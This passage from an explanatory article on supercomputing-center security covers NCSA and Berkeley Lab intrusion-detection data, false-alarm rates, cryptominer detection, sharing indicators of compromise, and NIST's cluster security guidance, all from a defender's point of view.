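An intruder who can't get root has a much harder time replacing the SSH programs and collecting other users' passwords. Krous and Sharma therefore considered delays in patching the Linux kernel especially dangerous. Patching works only against flaws that somebody has found and fixed, but the attack programs investigators recovered in Karlsruhe used flaws that had been public for years.

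Separate networks are a second barrier. The 2024 NIST guide *High-Performance Computing Security Architecture, Threat Analysis, and Security Posture* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues) recommends managing the machines over a dedicated network that only administrators can access. It also advises cleaning compute nodes between jobs, for example by restarting them, resetting the GPUs and checking that nobody has changed important files.

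A separate network protects a cluster only if the separation works in practice, which it did not at Fugaku. A center can test its own separation by having an administrator log in to the public web server and try to connect to the management machines from there.

### What NCSA's monitors caught

*Analysis of security data from a large computing organization* (Sharma, Kalbarczyk and colleagues, 2011) examines five years of incidents at NCSA and measures how long detection took. It also presents a model that describes an incident as a series of stages, and applies it to a case of credential theft.

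Krous and Sharma describe a case that shows why the sequence matters. A network monitor noticed a server downloading source code from an unofficial site, although that server normally downloaded only patches and approved software. The download alone might have had an innocent explanation, but connection records showed an SSH login at about the same time. Those records did not identify the user, so the name had to come from the server's log. That user had never connected from that address before. The staff searched the user's files and found one that a known attack program leaves behind when it gains root. The intruder had already replaced the SSH server and was recording passwords.

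Yang and colleagues later compared the successful attacks on NCSA with the alerts from Zeek, the program that monitors its network. The alerts revealed seven of the 11 attacks. The table shows six of the 11.

| What happened | Alerts about it | All alerts that day | How NCSA found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder scanned other machines from a stolen account | 22 | 163,878 | Zeek |
| Intruder took data through a stolen account | 0 | 82,959 | Another tool or outside party |
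| Intruder sent phishing emails from a stolen account | 0 | 134,847 | A user |
| Intruder mined cryptocurrency through a stolen account | 0 | 31,438 | Another tool or outside party |
| Intruder entered a database that had no password, then scanned other machines | 1,101 | 17,839 | Zeek |
| Someone mined bitcoin from an internal account | 1 | 24,921 | Zeek |

Zeek was good at detecting intruders who scanned or attacked other machines, but bad at detecting those who took a small amount of data or sent a few emails. This is a serious weakness for a supercomputing center, because an intruder quietly collecting passwords creates very little traffic.

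The database intrusion also shows how much these defenses depend on people. At 3:42 one morning in November 2021, an attacker logged in to a database under a username that had no password. Two minutes later the compromised server scanned 250 outside machines in five seconds, and Zeek raised its first alert. An analyst recognized the attack and cut the server off at 7:11. The same attacker had scanned NCSA's network on five days about a month earlier, but each scan caused only one alert, which was too weak a signal for anyone to act on.

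NCSA discovered attacks most often between 8 and 10 a.m., and more often on Mondays than on any other day, although more attacks began outside working hours than during them. It detected about two-thirds of the attacks on the day they began.

Network monitors also can't read SSH sessions, because they are encrypted. An instrumented SSH server solves this by sending a copy of users' commands to the monitoring system. NERSC has used one, and Krous and Sharma recommended the approach. The server can copy the commands because it has to decrypt them anyway, which is also why intruders replace SSH servers with their own. An intruder with root could replace the instrumented server too, but the monitoring system would already have the commands sent before then.

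### Fifty false alarms a day

From late 2020, an automatic system at NCSA blocked the most obvious attackers, but about 13,800 alerts a day remained, or roughly 1,500 for each of the security team's nine members. At least 49% of all alerts had harmless causes, such as tests by a security company that NCSA had hired. The most persistent apparent attacker, active on 573 days, was a test scanner that a team member had set up without documenting it.

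Only 1,114 of the 14.4 million alerts from December 2020 to July 2022 concerned successful attacks, and 1,101 of those came from the database intrusion. The other two attacks accounted for the remaining 13, or about one in every 1.1 million alerts.

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alerts when attacks are rare. Suppose a center has 50,000 legitimate logins a day and its detector wrongly flags 0.1% of them. That makes 50 false alerts a day. If each takes ten minutes to check, they occupy one analyst full time. If an intruder uses a stolen login once a week, the analyst has to check about 350 false alerts for every real one, even if the detector never misses an intrusion.

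Javed (2016), in *Detecting Credential Compromise in Enterprise Networks*, achieved a much lower rate at Berkeley Lab. Javed's detector considered where each user usually logged in from, whether the user seemed to be traveling, the reputation of the network address and the version of the SSH program. Javed also had to account for chains of connections, which can make a user's location misleading. For example, a physicist in Berkeley may log in to the lab directly, then connect to a machine in Switzerland and return to the lab from there. The lab's logs would then show the same person on two continents within minutes.

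The detector raised two or three alarms a week at a site with several thousand users. The lab's staff thought about a tenth of the alarms were suspicious enough to contact the user, or roughly one a month. Javed's three months of test data contained 120,015 logins, so if that period was typical, the detector raised about one alarm per 3,000 to 4,600 logins. At that rate, a center with 50,000 logins a day would get 11 to 16 alarms a day.

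The detector flagged an account that the lab knew an intruder had compromised. It also flagged a login that a remote collaborator was sharing with its owner, which was harmless. One known compromise is too few to estimate how many stolen logins the detector would miss. An intruder who connects from the victim's usual university would be hard to spot. The October 2010 intruder would have been even harder to spot, because typing into an open session creates no new login.

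Javed also looked for password guessing that ordinary limits miss. If 1,000 machines each try a few passwords, none of them fails often enough to look different from a forgetful user, but the site's total number of failed logins rises. Javed modeled how often legitimate users fail, watched for periods when the total was too high, and worked out which machines seemed to be acting together. The method found dozens of these attacks in eight years of Berkeley Lab's logs. Some lasted months, and a few succeeded.

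### Recognizing a miner

When an intruder used a stolen account to install cryptocurrency miners at NCSA, the network monitor Zeek raised no alert. NCSA then wrote rules to detect mining, which later caught someone mining bitcoin from an internal account. These two cases don't establish how often the rules would miss mining, especially by someone trying to avoid detection.

A detector can also monitor a job's behavior. A miner repeats the same short calculation, writes almost no results and has little need to exchange data with other compute nodes, whereas a climate simulation exchanges data constantly and saves large files. But some legitimate programs, such as those that run thousands of independent random trials, resemble miners, so a match justifies asking the user about the job, not stopping it.

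An intruder can avoid an alarm for high processor load by slowing the miner down, as the attackers at Tesla did, but the miner then earns less. A miner that would earn $10 a day at full speed earns $1 at a tenth of the speed, so the intruder needs ten times as many machines to earn the same amount. A slower miner still repeats the same calculation, so a detector that checks the type of work is more likely to catch it than one that measures only the load.

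Intruders can easily rename the mining program, but this only evades people and tools that rely on names. The miner also has to send its results somewhere. Intruders in Europe in 2020 hid the destination by passing the traffic through other hijacked machines. This gets around a list of known mining pools, but not a rule against lasting connections from compute nodes to the outside.

### When warnings arrive too late

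A site that finds an intruder can help others by sharing indicators of compromise. NCSA learned of two of the four attacks that Zeek missed from other tools or outside parties, such as a mailing list for network administrators. In 2020, other British centers sent Bath the names of the hidden files to look for.

Some indicators go out of date quickly. About 75% of the attacking addresses that NCSA blocked were active on only one day, so a weekly list of addresses would be of limited use. Most of those addresses belonged to machines scanning the internet, though, and a careful intruder may keep an address for longer. A checksum stops matching as soon as an intruder recompiles the program. A description of what the intruder does, such as leaving a hidden file that gives root access to anyone who runs it, is harder to evade.

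Victims also delay warnings while they investigate. NCSA's investigations after 2016 took 53 days on average, and the longest took 253. A brief early warning, like the one RIKEN could have sent to the other Japanese centers, lets recipients require a second factor or watch certain accounts while the investigation continues.

Indicators published late can still help a site that has kept its logs. EGI published its indicators in May 2020, two to six months after the break-ins at the German centers. NCSA keeps its network connection records for two years, and a center with the same policy could have searched back to the earliest of those break-ins. A site that deletes its records after 30 days could have checked only for an intruder who was still active or had left files behind.

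Computing centers also have institutional reasons for not sharing information about attacks. In a talk for NIST, Guo (2024) said that computing centers often work in isolation, that they can't make some information public, and that their systems differ so much that one center's solution may not suit another. Sharing also doesn't help the first victim of an attack. Some of the password-guessing attacks that Javed found seemed to target only Berkeley Lab, so nobody else could have warned it.

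### What NIST asks for

NIST has published two guides to cluster security. SP 800-223, the 2024 guide by Guo and colleagues, describes the parts of a cluster and the threats to each, and is intended as a conceptual guide rather than a checklist. SP 800-234 is closer to a checklist. It starts from NIST's standard set of 287 security controls for moderate-risk systems and adapts 60 of them to clusters. NIST's *High-Performance Computing Security Working Group* page gives the final version's release date as May 4, 2026, a year after the public draft. Universities and companies are not required to follow it.

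The draft, *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025), explains the adaptations in detail. Its main demands include:

- Everyone needs a second factor to enter the cluster, and again to switch to a different identity inside it.
- Users may reach only the compute nodes that the scheduler has assigned to them.
- Only administrators may log in to the management and storage servers, and they should reach the management servers by a different route from the one users take.
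- Administrators should use a separate, ordinary account for their own research.
- If a center can't log everything in detail, it should give priority to the management servers, then the login nodes.

The draft also accepts some risks to keep clusters usable. A user who logs in with a code may move between nodes without entering another. Encrypting all traffic inside a cluster may not be practical. Asking users to log in again during a long session often causes trouble, so centers frequently set the time limit to "infinity".

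That last concession conflicts with the lesson Krous and Sharma drew from the October 2010 break-in, where the intruder used a session that had stayed open. The draft's partial solution is to separate the session from the work. Programs such as tmux keep a user's work running after the connection ends, and the user can return to it later. A center can then close idle sessions without destroying anyone's calculation.

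### Does security slow down science?

Researchers reasonably object to many of these controls because security takes computing time and attention away from science. Guo and colleagues acknowledge in the 2024 guide that some users value security only if it does not slow the system much. The largest measured burden in this history is still the performance lost to the Spectre and Meltdown patches, which can reach 40%.

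A second authentication factor uses almost no computing time. A scientist who types a code twice each working day, taking 15 seconds each time, spends about two hours a year on it. By comparison, the break-in at Bath closed its cluster for nine days. The second factor is a bigger problem for automated work, as research groups in Karlsruhe found in 2020.

How much computing time other controls take up depends on the jobs a cluster runs. If a compute node takes five minutes to restart and a center restarts it after every job, the restarts take up less than 0.2% of the node's time when jobs last 48 hours, but a third when they last ten minutes. The 2024 guide therefore recommends that centers balance cleaning nodes against keeping them busy. It also recommends that they measure how much each security tool slows their systems, use different controls for different kinds of nodes, and plan for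 security when they design a cluster, because tools added later tend to slow it more.

Traffic inspection involves such a compromise. A firewall that examines every packet can delay large transfers between laboratories. The 2025 draft suggests that centers inspect a copy of the traffic instead and let the original pass at full speed. This avoids the delay, but the monitor can raise an alarm only after an intruder's first packets have gone through.
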